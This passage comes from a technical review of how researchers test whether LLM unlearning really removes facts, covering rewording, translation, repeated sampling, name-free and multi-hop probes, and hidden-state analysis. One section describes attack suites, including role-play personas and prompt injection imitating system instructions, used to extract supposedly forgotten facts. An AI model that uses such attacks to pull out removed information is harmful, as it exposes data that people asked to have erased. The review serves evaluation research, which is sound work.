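Recovery also depends on how readily a model answers. LUNAR scores 81.82% on multi-turn prompts, almost twice the original model's score, and names the subject more often too, even though unlearning cannot have added to its knowledge of these musicians. The models may not all have answered the same prompts. The direct-profile percentages fit 70 prompts for the original model and ERUF but 66 for the others, though a difference that small can hardly explain the near doubling.

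ERUF's 5.04% on mixed queries is also ambiguous. One example prompt hints at a forgotten singer-songwriter and asks the model to answer only a question about Adele. A correct answer about Adele may well contain words from the forgotten singer's keyword list, so the 5.04% could mean either that ERUF keeps the forgotten singer out of the answer or that it makes the model give less information about Adele. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that ERUF can suppress information about related musicians it was not supposed to forget.

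ERUF looks less effective when tested with another team's questions. Four of the musicians are also targets in the RWKU benchmark, and Mahmood and colleagues tested ERUF on the benchmark's adversarial questions about them. They scored the responses with ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the response. The average score fell by about half, from 0.54 to 0.28.

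### Rewording, translating and adding a step

An unlearned model can fail to answer a question as originally worded but still answer it when it is reworded. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) give an example from UGBench, their benchmark for this problem. They asked an unlearned Llama 2 7B about the genre of an invented author, and it wrongly answered travelogues, but it gave the right answer, French literature, when they rephrased the question.

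On average, though, rewording does not make these models leak more. UGBench covers 13 unlearning methods and includes a reference model that was never taught the material. For ten TOFU authors unlearned with gradient ascent, the probability of the right answer was 83% with the original questions and 60% with the rephrased ones, compared with 15% and 12% for the reference model. Both wordings therefore show that the unlearned model retained much of the information, and checking the probabilities on the original questions would have been enough to reveal this. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to keep general ability at a similar level, which can leave the unlearning weak.

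Training a model to prefer "I don't know" left much of the knowledge in place, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. When the model was also trained on the retain set, its ROUGE score on rephrased questions was 28 out of 100, below the reference model's 36, but it still assigned the right answers a probability of 65%, compared with the reference model's 12%.

Unlearning works less well on questions that add a step of reasoning. If a model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, a reversed question is "Who is Prince William's father?" and a one-hop question is "When is the birthday of Prince Charles's son?" Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model after unlearning with NPO plus training on the retain set. Its ROUGE score was 58 on the forget set, 59 on rephrased questions and 74 on one-hop questions.

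On Phi, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent scored 84 on reversed questions and 99 on one-hop questions, while the never-taught reference scored about 50 on both. However, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the question dataset before unlearning. If that training included the one-hop pairs, the model could have learned their answers directly and would not need to reason through the forgotten link.

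*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) warned that unlearning with English examples alone does not guarantee the same result in other languages. The ERUF results fit this warning, since recovery is 32.81% on multilingual probes and 12.86% on direct ones. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found much less leakage when they asked four unlearned models 40 questions about two TOFU authors, translated into seven languages. Only 2.95% of the 1,116 responses had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, their threshold for a leak.

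This low figure may partly reflect the scoring. ROUGE counts shared words, so a correct answer in Hindi would barely match an English reference. A German response that repeats the author's name shares several words with the English reference. That would help explain why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese show no leaks, while German shows exactly 10% for all four models. Gupta's team did not check the threshold against human judgements. The two studies also used different prompts. The ERUF probes supply a clue and request an answer in another language, while Gupta's team translated the plain question.

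### Pressing models that pass the standard test

Models can score well on TOFU's forget quality and still give the facts when pressed. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU, then unlearned two authors with each of NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which penalises the true answer and rewards a plausible alternative. They also tried two methods that work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, but did not attack these because their forget quality collapsed on larger forget sets.

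The attacks come in eight suites, which fall into four categories:

- Role-play (one suite) gives the model a persona.
- Prompt injection (two suites) adds a claim of authority or text that imitates system instructions.
- Rephrasing (four suites) puts the question in a direct, hypothetical, multiple-choice or step-by-step form.
- Knowledge routing (one suite) asks the model to complete a text.

A second language model writes the prompts and revises those that fail. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scores each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it reveals. An attack counts as successful if the score exceeds 0.2. With 40 questions and eight suites, there are 320 attacks per method.

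| Model | Forget quality | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

RMU does worst on both measures. SimNPO has the best forget quality, while NPO resists attacks slightly better. The top three methods are within 2.5 points of each other on attack success, or eight responses out of 320, so chance could account for their order. More importantly, attack success barely drops below its level before unlearning, even though forget quality ranges from good to nearly perfect.

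The direct suite, which asks the question in nearly plain form, already succeeds 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The prompt-injection suites reach 82.5% to 90%, so pressure adds fairly little. Much of the contrast between forget quality and attack success must come from how they are measured. Forget quality compares probabilities with those of the never-taught reference, whereas attack success applies a fixed threshold to the text without a reference. Forget quality can also miss large differences when there are so few questions. With 40 questions, the gap between the two curves must be about 33 percentage points before the underlying test detects it, compared with almost 10 with 400.

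The judge scores some wrong answers too high and some correct answers too low. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to a response that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. In another, it gave 0.190, just under the threshold, to a response that stated the correct answer outright. Ten hand-picked examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

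Gupta and colleagues also report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L ($r = 0.924$). This is weak support for the scores, because a wrong answer shares most of its words with the right one when both follow the same sentence pattern, as with the invented parents.

### Asking the same question many times

The ERUF probes use one response per prompt, built from the most likely token at each step. Chatbots usually sample from the probabilities instead, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Suppose that a model gives the forgotten fact in 2% of its samples. If samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 is

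$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this idea into a metric. They draw $k$ independent responses to a question, score each for leakage from 0 to 1, and take the expected value of the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If each score is either 0 or 1, this equals the probability that at least one response leaks. With a graded score such as ROUGE it doesn't, since a value of 0.6 could come from many partial matches. To estimate it for a yes-or-no score, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n = 200$ responses, count the $c$ leaks, and average over every possible choice of $k$ responses:

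$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On TOFU they count a leak when a separate model judges that the response implies the reference answer. They reject ROUGE for this dataset, because the reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words carry the fact. These are their results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=32$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
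| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Never-taught reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

Leaks are concentrated in certain questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, eight samples per question would reveal 84% of the answers, but they reveal only 48%. A tester therefore learns more by covering many questions than by sampling a few of them many times.

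Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. Top-$p$ sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. With $p = 0.2$, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities, but with $p = 1$ it grew steeply. A developer who tests with a low $p$ could therefore miss leaks that appear when someone else runs the model with a higher $p$.

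Even the reference gives a matching answer to 62% of the questions within 128 samples, so most of NPO's score of 0.745 is not evidence of memory. The relevant measure is NPO's excess over the reference, which grows from 0.04 with one sample to 0.12 with 32, then stays at that level. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that NPO left behind, but far less than the raw score suggests.

BLUR-NPO, a relative of NPO, leaks less than the reference, and RULE, a method from the same team, leaks almost nothing. A score far below an ignorant model's means the model avoids right answers it would sometimes reach by guessing. RULE also samples responses during training, finds those that leak and adds them to the forget set, so it trains against much the same thing the test measures.

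### What a model that was never taught would answer

Prompts can give away part of the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests often give the model new information, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew, and recommends adding as little as possible. In one of Reisizadeh's examples, the question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The model retrained without the article produced the right number, 669, in one of 64 samples, possibly by guessing numbers close to 666.

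Gupta and colleagues illustrate SimNPO's failure with a response that gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City. The author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that had never been trained on facts about him might well give the same answer. Another response that they count as a clear leak states that he is male.

Other examples from their audit are much harder to explain by guessing. After NPO, a model repeated almost word for word a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents shaped his writing. If models mainly leaked answers that are easy to guess, the same questions should also leak across methods, but the leakage scores of different methods correlate only weakly, between −0.02 and 0.29. This is only moderate evidence against guessing as the main explanation, because errors by the judge would also weaken the correlation.

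Neither Mahmood's nor Gupta's team reports recovery rates for a model that was never taught the forgotten material, although Gupta's team needed such a model to compute forget quality. Without that model's attack success rate, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% comes from knowledge that survived unlearning. A rate of 20% would be strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a rate of 70% would mean that most of the apparent leakage was guesswork or judging errors.

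Recovering a fact refutes the claim that a model has forgotten it, provided the fact is too specific to guess and the prompt did not supply it, but a failed attempt shows only that this search found nothing. Gupta's attacking model could revise prompts that failed, and more revisions would probably have raised the success rate. Mahmood's team took one response per prompt, and they accept that a broader search might recover more. A recovery rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the sampling settings and the number of prompts, retries and samples.

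A model that does well on one family of probes can still do badly on another. ERUF names the subject in 1.43% of responses to direct-profile prompts but in 24.86% under instruction pressure, and someone who wants the fact can choose which questions to ask.

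## Tests that leave out the entity's name

Most unlearning data name the entity. Most TOFU questions name the author, and Yamashita and colleagues collect a forget set by searching for the target's name. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) had a language model write a forget set about Elon Musk and told it to name him in every pair. Training on such pairs lowers the probability of the facts when the prompt contains "Elon Musk", but it does not necessarily weaken the link from "founder of the Boring Company" to his name, or the links between facts about him.

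Name-free probes check whether those other links survive. They come in several kinds, which differ in how much they give away:

| Kind of probe | What the prompt gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | A pen name, nickname or shortened name | Which novels did Richard Bachman publish? |
| Description | A role, a genre or achievements | Which novelist from Maine is best known for horror? |
| Relation clue | A person or work directly connected to the entity | Whose novel did Stanley Kubrick film as *The Shining*? |
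| Masked name | A sentence with the name blanked out | ____ published *Carrie* in 1974. Who is missing? |
| Multi-hop question | A clue that leads to the entity through an unstated step | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? |

An alias works almost like another spelling of the name. In the multi-hop question, the model has to connect Jack Torrance to *The Shining*, and then *The Shining* to Stephen King.

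### ERUF without the full name

For a name-free audit of Llama 3.1 8B, Mahmood and colleagues wrote 1,415 prompts about the same 11 musicians as before. They report results for the 750 prompts that all the compared models had completed. They don't say whether those 750 are a representative sample.

| Model | Responses with an alias | Average share of keywords | Average target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
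| Original | 31.1% | 17.9% | 0.0423 |
| OPT-OUT | 31.8% | 17.9% | 0.0418 |
| SimNPO | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0.0374 |
| LUNAR | 26.7% | 14.1% | 0.0332 |
| ReGLU | 15.2% | 19.3% | 0.0369 |
| ERUF | 7.0% | 4.7% | 0.0115 |

ERUF cuts all three measures by about three quarters, while OPT-OUT scores almost the same as the original model. On the audit's mixed queries, ERUF also lowers the rate of alias hits from 1.8% to 0.72%. Those rates are consistent with five and two leaks in 278 prompts, so the 60% reduction could reflect a difference of only three answers.

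The larger set of adversarial probes from the last section included four name-free families. "Recovery" follows the same permissive rule.

| Probe family | Recovery: original | OPT-OUT | ReGLU | ERUF | Alias hits: original | ReGLU | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 88.89% | 73.94% | 93.94% | 22.47% | 57.78% | 36.97% | 7.87% |
| Description | 69.71% | 52.53% | 81.82% | 21.26% | 18.75% | 4.04% | 9.66% |
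| Relation clue | 79.00% | 55.05% | 72.73% | 15.53% | 37.90% | 4.55% | 9.13% |
| Masked name | 40.00% | 45.45% | 63.64% | 21.67% | 16.67% | 3.64% | 5.00% |

ERUF has the lowest recovery in every family, but ReGLU's responses name the subject less often in three of the four. OPT-OUT does better here than in the audit. Its responses to alias prompts name the subject 37.58% of the time, compared with 57.78% for the original model. The two tests use similar kinds of question, so it is unclear why only one shows an effect.

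ERUF's alias hits are more informative when compared with the original model's. ERUF names the subject about 2% as often as the original does on direct-profile questions, 14% as often with aliases, 24% with relation clues, 30% with masked names and 52% with descriptions. The masked-name figure probably comes from only 60 prompts, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if unlearning had mostly blocked recall that starts from the name.

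Another of Mahmood's tests, modelled on RWKU, supports the same conclusion. Before unlearning, the model named the subject in 82.2% of responses to direct-profile prompts and 78.6% of responses to alias prompts. After ERUF, the rates were 0% and 16.1%.

Some of these prompts contain part of the answer. One alias prompt is a request for trivia about "T. Swift", and one relation clue includes a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady, an alias of Eminem. A model can score an alias hit just by repeating such a clue. By contrast, one description prompt is about which category of music fits a Bollywood singer. A correct answer needn't name anyone, so alias hits would be rare even for a model with detailed knowledge of the singer.

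### How ShadowBench builds and scores a question

ShadowBench tests whether a model can link two facts about an unnamed person. In one question, the clue is that "the subject" founded Blue Origin in 2000. The right option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon, and the model can find it by working out that both descriptions fit Jeff Bezos.

Maharjan and Liu build the questions in four steps:

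1. They choose people and other entities from technology, tennis and acting. A popularity score, based mainly on Wikipedia page views, gives them a famous group (the top 10%) and an obscure group (the bottom 10% of those with long enough articles).
2. They extract facts from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia, replace names and gendered pronouns with "the subject", and check by hand that each fact points to only one entity.
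3. They pair each fact with every other fact about the same entity. One serves as the clue and the other as the right answer, so ten facts give 90 questions.
4. They add three wrong options about other entities. Guessing would therefore score 25%.

The wrong options went through three versions to remove shortcuts that models could use to eliminate them. In the first version, a "she" in the question could rule out male candidates, and dates could rule out people from another era. The second version removed the pronouns and used only people within 25 years of the target. Phrases such as "Best Actress" could still give away the target's gender, so the third version matched the options by gender. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on famous actors fell from 57% to 48% to 44% over the three versions, which suggests that the shortcuts had inflated its score.

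A control puts the name back into the question. On obscure actors, GPT-5.4 scores 77.6% with the name and 56.9% without it. On famous actors, it scores 96.8% and 95.4%. Maharjan and Liu conclude that models depend on the name to retrieve facts. But the nameless question also requires an extra fact, because the model must first work out whom the clue describes, so some of the gap would appear even if the name had no special role. For the same reason, a low name-free score after unlearning is hard to interpret without the original model's score on the same questions.

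For the unlearning experiment, Maharjan and Liu keep only the questions that the original model answered correctly after naming the entity in its reasoning, so the original model's accuracy is 100% by selection. After unlearning, they measure accuracy and the latent entity leakage rate (LELR). Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model chooses the correct option. LELR is the share of prompts for which the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, contains the entity's full name or another identifying token.

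A high LELR doesn't show that models bring up forgotten people unprompted. Maharjan and Liu describe the models as covertly reconstructing the forgotten identity, but they prompt the model to work out which real entity the question and each option describe, and the prompt's worked example includes "Marie Curie" and the names of the other candidates. A high LELR still shows that the model can produce Musk's name from a description, which a model with no knowledge of him could not do.

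Counting names also misses traces that reveal a fact without using a name. *R-TOFU* (2025) instead has a language model rate how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer, where 0 means no trace of it.

### Forgetting Elon Musk and forgetting his neighbours

Maharjan and Liu unlearned Musk from Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, and from Llama 3 8B. They used 300 question-answer pairs about him and three methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. They added a penalty (KL in the table) to the last two to keep the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. The neighbours in the table are related entities that the model should still know, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

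| Model and method | Accuracy on Musk | Accuracy on neighbours | LELR | Utility perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference + KL | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO + KL | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% | 34.2 |
| Llama, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 0% | 57.5 |
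| Llama, gradient difference + KL | 40.0% | 52.0% | 2.5% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO + KL | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% | 82.3 |

Qwen's accuracy on Musk stays well above chance. If the model either knows the answer or guesses among four options, its accuracy $a$ and the share $k$ that it knows are related by

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This gives a $k$ of 45% to 58% for the three unlearned Qwen models. Together with the high LELR, this is good evidence that unlearning left much of the knowledge about Musk in place.

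Little of the accuracy loss was specific to Musk, as the neighbour column shows. Gradient difference lowered accuracy by 31 points on Musk and by 26 points on people the model was supposed to remember. The Qwen percentages are consistent with 77 questions about Musk and either 95 or 99 about neighbours. With samples of that size, the two accuracies must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only gradient ascent exceeds that threshold, with a difference of 18 points. The real threshold is higher because many questions reuse the same facts.

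Because the original model starts at 100%, any change to its weights can only lower the score. The selection of questions affects the Musk and neighbour questions in the same way, so the gap between their scores is a fairer measure than the drop in either score alone. As with other real people, there is no reference model that was never taught about Musk to compare with.

Llama seems to have forgotten more, with accuracies of 35% to 40% and an LELR of 0% after gradient ascent. But its knowledge of the neighbours collapsed too. After NPO, it was only 1.5 points better on neighbours than on Musk. After gradient ascent, the perplexity of correct answers to direct questions about retained subjects rose from 2.9 to about 3 million. A model in that state may fail to name Musk because it can no longer reason through the task. Maharjan and Liu acknowledge this, attributing Llama's forgetting to damaged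 weights.

Maharjan and Liu call the Qwen result an "illusion of forgetting", meaning that the unlearned model fails direct questions but passes ones that leave out the name. Their direct-question scores only partly support this. They chose models that no longer produced Musk's name when asked directly, and the perplexity of the correct answers rose sharply. But the ROUGE score of the model's own answers fell only from 0.311 to 0.272 with gradient ascent and to 0.282 with gradient difference.

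With NPO, ROUGE fell to 0.112, but it fell almost as far on the retain set, from 0.272 to 0.102. A gentler NPO run had already cut ROUGE to 0.100 while barely raising the perplexity of the correct answers, from 2.5 to 2.8. This looks more like a change in how the model words its answers than like forgetting. So the questions that omit the name do reveal retained knowledge, but the direct questions had not clearly shown that this knowledge was gone.

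### Does the model need to write the name?

A name in the reasoning trace might be incidental, so Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They call this direct causal evidence that the model uses the name as a bridge between the two facts.

The drop is suggestive, but banning any important word might disrupt the reasoning. A comparison run with a different banned word would help separate the two effects. The starting score of 100% again comes from selection, so some of the drop could be ordinary variation between runs. The 63% is also puzzling, because each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so a single run can only produce an even percentage.

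Even taken at face value, 63% is far above chance. The model could often link the two facts without writing the name, so a low LELR is poor evidence of forgetting. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a different set-up, where suppressing the trace raised answer accuracy to its ceiling in one run. Tests need to measure what a model writes in its reasoning separately from what it can answer.

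### Famous and obscure entities

Maharjan and Liu unlearned other entities from Qwen with NPO and the KL penalty to see whether the result extends beyond Musk. The "famous technology" row repeats the result for Musk.

| Domain | Group | Accuracy | LELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Famous | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Technology | Obscure | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | Famous | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Tennis | Obscure | 60.0% | 0% |
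| Acting | Famous | 36.6% | 76.7% |
| Acting | Obscure | 62.5% | 0% |

For famous entities, the model usually writes the forgotten name in its reasoning. For obscure ones, it never writes the name but still picks the right option 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu explain this by direct associations between attributes, which let the model link two facts without identifying the person. They consider these associations the more serious privacy risk, because a name filter would not catch them.

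The results for the famous actors don't fit this account neatly. The model names the entity in 76.7% of traces but answers only 36.6% of questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It can often get from a description to the name, but seldom from the name to the second fact. The forget data may have trained it to avoid facts that follow a name, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same method left much more of the second step intact for Musk and the famous tennis target.

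The evidence for obscure entities is limited. Each has an average of 8 to 11 questions in the full benchmark, and Maharjan and Liu use only those the original model answered correctly. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 62.5% are consistent with 9 correct answers out of 10, 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 8. If the tennis result is based on five questions, random guessing would do at least as well about 10% of the time.

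There may also have been little knowledge to unlearn. The original Qwen scores 41% on obscure actors across the benchmark. By the formula above, it answers about 21% of the questions from knowledge and another 20% by lucky guesses. Maharjan and Liu try to exclude lucky answers by requiring the original model to name the entity, so it is surprising that the LELR fell to exactly 0% in all three domains while accuracy held up. The model may have been matching clues to options by country, period or type of work. Such guesses would survive unlearning because they don't depend on knowledge of the person.

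### Questions drawn from the model's own knowledge

ShadowBench takes its facts from Wikipedia, so the tester has to find out afterwards which of them a model knows. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) get the facts from the model itself. Before unlearning, they ask it several questions about an entity, such as who the person is, what they are known for and whom they are connected to. A language model then breaks the answers into triplets, for example (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).

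The process then repeats for each new item. Asking about *The Shining* brings up Jack Torrance, and asking about Torrance brings up his job as a caretaker. To keep the search manageable, each step expands fewer items than the last. Testers also use the original model to identify which items are relevant to the entity and which names refer to the same thing. For a person in RWKU, the knowledge graph has about 58 items after one step and 141 after three. Building it takes between 228 and 1,942 model calls, but testers can reuse it for every unlearning method.

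Each path through this graph becomes a question. A one-hop question might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A two-hop question might be "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?", and a three-hop question might be "Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" Many of the one-hop questions already leave out King's name, so comparing one-hop and three-hop questions mainly tests distance from the entity.

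Shah and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B. One only adds an instruction to the prompt. ULD (unlearning via logit difference) trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the main model's. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

| Accuracy on RWKU entities | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
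|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| ULD | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% |
| Task vectors | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |

After unlearning, accuracy rises with each added hop for all 12 methods, even though the original model does worse on longer questions. As a share of what the original could answer, the average rises from 20% at one hop to 28% at two and 40% at three. The pattern also holds for Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, with three-hop averages of 37.3% and 32.7%. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also finds that attacks recover multi-hop answers more often than single-hop ones for five unlearning methods on most of the models it tests.

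When Shah's team replaced the intermediate items in two-hop questions with aliases, average accuracy rose by less, from 27.0% to 29.4%. These aliases rename something like a book or character that links the two hops, whereas ERUF's alias probes rename the forgotten person. Asking the model to solve the question step by step left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 26.9%.

These results cover only about six people, because each run unlearned 1% of RWKU's 200 targets and the reported scores average three runs. Shah and colleagues say that they test only facts the original model can retrieve, yet that model scores 84.1% on three-hop questions, so either the filter let through some facts it can't retrieve or the model's answers vary.

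It is still strange that the models do better on harder questions. To answer the Jack Torrance question step by step, a model has to know both which book he is in and who wrote it. If the author step succeeds only 20.1% of the time, as the one-hop average suggests, two-hop accuracy should be no higher than that, even if the model always gets the book right. It probably gets some books wrong, since the unlearned models correctly answered only 61.7% of questions about facts next to the target, down from 98.9%.

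One explanation is that the unlearned models connect Jack Torrance directly to Stephen King, because the two names often appear together in training texts. Another is that the one-hop and two-hop questions concern different facts, some of which unlearning affected less. Shah and colleagues suggest that models answering two-hop questions retrieve the author in later layers, which unlearning may leave intact, but they analyzed only one example of this, about Stephen King.

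The multi-hop test ranks the 12 unlearning methods fairly similarly to RWKU's own questions, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. So multi-hop questions change the estimate of how much knowledge remains more than they change the order of the methods. On TOFU, average accuracy was 20.6% on one-hop questions and 33.7% on three-hop questions. The results don't include a reference model that was never taught the facts, though one would have been feasible, so it's unclear how much of the 33.7% a model could reach by guessing.

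### When the prompt supplies the answer

If an unlearned model answers "Elon Musk" when asked who founded the Boring Company, it has retained a fact about him, even if it reached the name through several steps. The question contains no part of his name, and a model that had never encountered him would almost never guess it. Asking for the surname of Tabitha King's husband is a weaker test because the question contains the likely answer.

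Longer prompts can supply nearly everything except the name. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) includes a test that gives the unlearned model a Wikipedia passage with every mention of the entity masked. The model should not be able to identify the entity. If it names the person, it can still link the details in the passage to the name. But the passage states the person's birthplace, work and relatives, so the answer can't show whether the model would have known these facts unaided.

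A model can also deduce a forgotten fact from facts it was allowed to keep. For example, a model meant to forget who Harry Potter's father is can still work out the answer if it retains the facts that Lily is his mother and that James is Lily's husband. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps which retained facts support each target fact, so that unlearning can cover the supporting facts too.

Whether such a deduction counts as a failure depends on the aim. A never-taught reference model trained on the retain set would also know about Lily and James and might make the same deduction, so by that standard the unlearned model has not failed. But someone who asked a developer to make the fact inaccessible would still have reason to complain. The two aims conflict less when the target is a whole person, because most facts that support the deduction are then about the target and belong in the forget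 set.

Multiple-choice options give a model another way to answer correctly without knowing about the entity. In one ShadowBench question, the clue concerns the Boring Company's tunnels, and the correct option describes someone who supplied the idea and early money for the solar company SolarCity. If the other options described founders of social networks, a model could pick the SolarCity option because both ventures involve large physical infrastructure. Showing the options without the clue would reveal whether the correct one stands out, but it would miss this kind of match. A test for the match could replace the clue with a similar fact about someone who appears in none of the options. If the model still chose the SolarCity option, its original answer would be weak evidence that it remembered Musk.

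## Tests that read the model's hidden states

Testers who have the weights can look for facts that survive in the hidden states without reaching the output. They mainly use four tools:

| Tool | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state drift | Hidden states of the original and the unlearned model for the same prompts | Measure the angle between them | A distance | It shows movement, not content |
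| Linear probe | Hidden states, each with a label | Train a simple classifier, then test it on new examples | An accuracy | The probe learns the labels from its own training |
| Logit lens | A hidden state from any layer | Apply the model's output layer to it | A ranking of tokens | It misses facts in a form the output layer can't read |
| Generative probe | Hidden states for questions with known answers | Train a new output layer to write the answers | Text | The probe learns or guesses the answers |

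### How far the hidden states moved

Mahmood and colleagues measured drift for ERUF on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each prompt $x$ through the original model and the unlearned one, pooled the hidden states at layer $\ell$ over the prompt's tokens, and compared the results:

$$D_\ell(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h^0_\ell(x),\, h^u_\ell(x)\big)$$

A drift of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a drift of 1 means that they are at right angles. To see whether the change was selective, they divided the drift on prompts about the forgotten musicians, $D^F_\ell$, by the drift on generic harmless prompts, $D^B_\ell$:

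$$\mathrm{SRS}_\ell = \frac{D^F_\ell}{\max(D^B_\ell,\, 10^{-12})}$$

For ERUF, the drift is 0.0425 on forget prompts and 0.00717 on harmless ones, a ratio of 5.9. These values correspond to angles of about 17° and 7°. The ratio between the angles is smaller because, for small angles, one minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle.

Mahmood's team argues that a model that had only learned to refuse could change its text without selectively shifting its hidden states. But ERUF's adapter changes only attention matrices, so the output matrix stays fixed, and the model can start refusing questions about a singer only if its last hidden state changes on those questions. A model that had only learned to refuse would therefore also show a selective shift, at least in the last layer.

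Drift also can't show whether a fact is still in the model. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, one for the topic, one for refusing, and one for the author of *Carrie*. The third number is 0.1 in a model that learned "King" and −0.1 in a model that learned "Crane".

| | "King" model | "Crane" model | Drift | Can the third number reveal the author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (1, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, −0.1) | – | Yes |
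| Method A | (0, 1, 0.1) | (0, 1, −0.1) | 0.99 | Yes |
| Method B | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.005 | No |

Method A turns the hidden state almost 90° and keeps the fact. Method B barely moves it and removes the fact.

Mahmood and colleagues ran a more direct check in the ERUF paper's tests of the add-on module. They measured how well a subject's signature separates prompts about the subject from other prompts, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. With the default settings, $d$ fell from 0.82 to 0.60 in one run and to 0.67 in the other. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random prompt about the subject would score above a random control prompt 72% of the time before unlearning and 66% to 68% afterwards, where 50% would mean no separation. Most of the signature therefore remained. This doesn't prove that the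 model still holds the facts, because a model must recognise a singer to refuse questions about her. But it doesn't fit well with the phrase "Entity-Signature Erasure" in the paper's title.

The same paper compares ERUF's hidden-state results with those of other methods. The last two columns of the table below give the probability mass on the subject's tokens across 10 and 30 generated tokens.

| Model | Forget drift | Harmless drift | Ratio | 10-token mass | 30-token mass |
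|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | about 0.0019 | 0.000126 |
| OPT-OUT | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 0.0459 | 0.0310 |
| LUNAR | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0644 | 0.0636 |
| ReGLU | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.9 | 0.0101 | 0.00473 |
| SimNPO | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.3 | 0.0407 | 0.0400 |
| ERUF | 0.0425 | 0.0072 | 5.9 | 0.000084 | 0.000087 |

The figure of 0.0019 for the original model follows from the 95.6% reduction that the paper reports for ERUF.

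The mass columns don't look comparable across rows. The 30-token mass of the four competing methods ranges from 38 times (ReGLU) to 505 times (LUNAR) that of the original model. OPT-OUT's is 246 times as high, although OPT-OUT barely moved the hidden states and scored almost the same as the original model in the name-free audit. SimNPO's 10-token mass is about 21 times the original's, but its EL10 in the same paper is 0.82, which means a decrease. Most likely, the competing methods were tested with different prompts or a different token list. These columns therefore can't show that ERUF beats them.

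In ERUF's own row, the mass fell by 96% over the first 10 tokens but by only 31% over the first 30, so most of the reduction comes at the start of the answer, where a refusal would appear. Both masses are very small, though.

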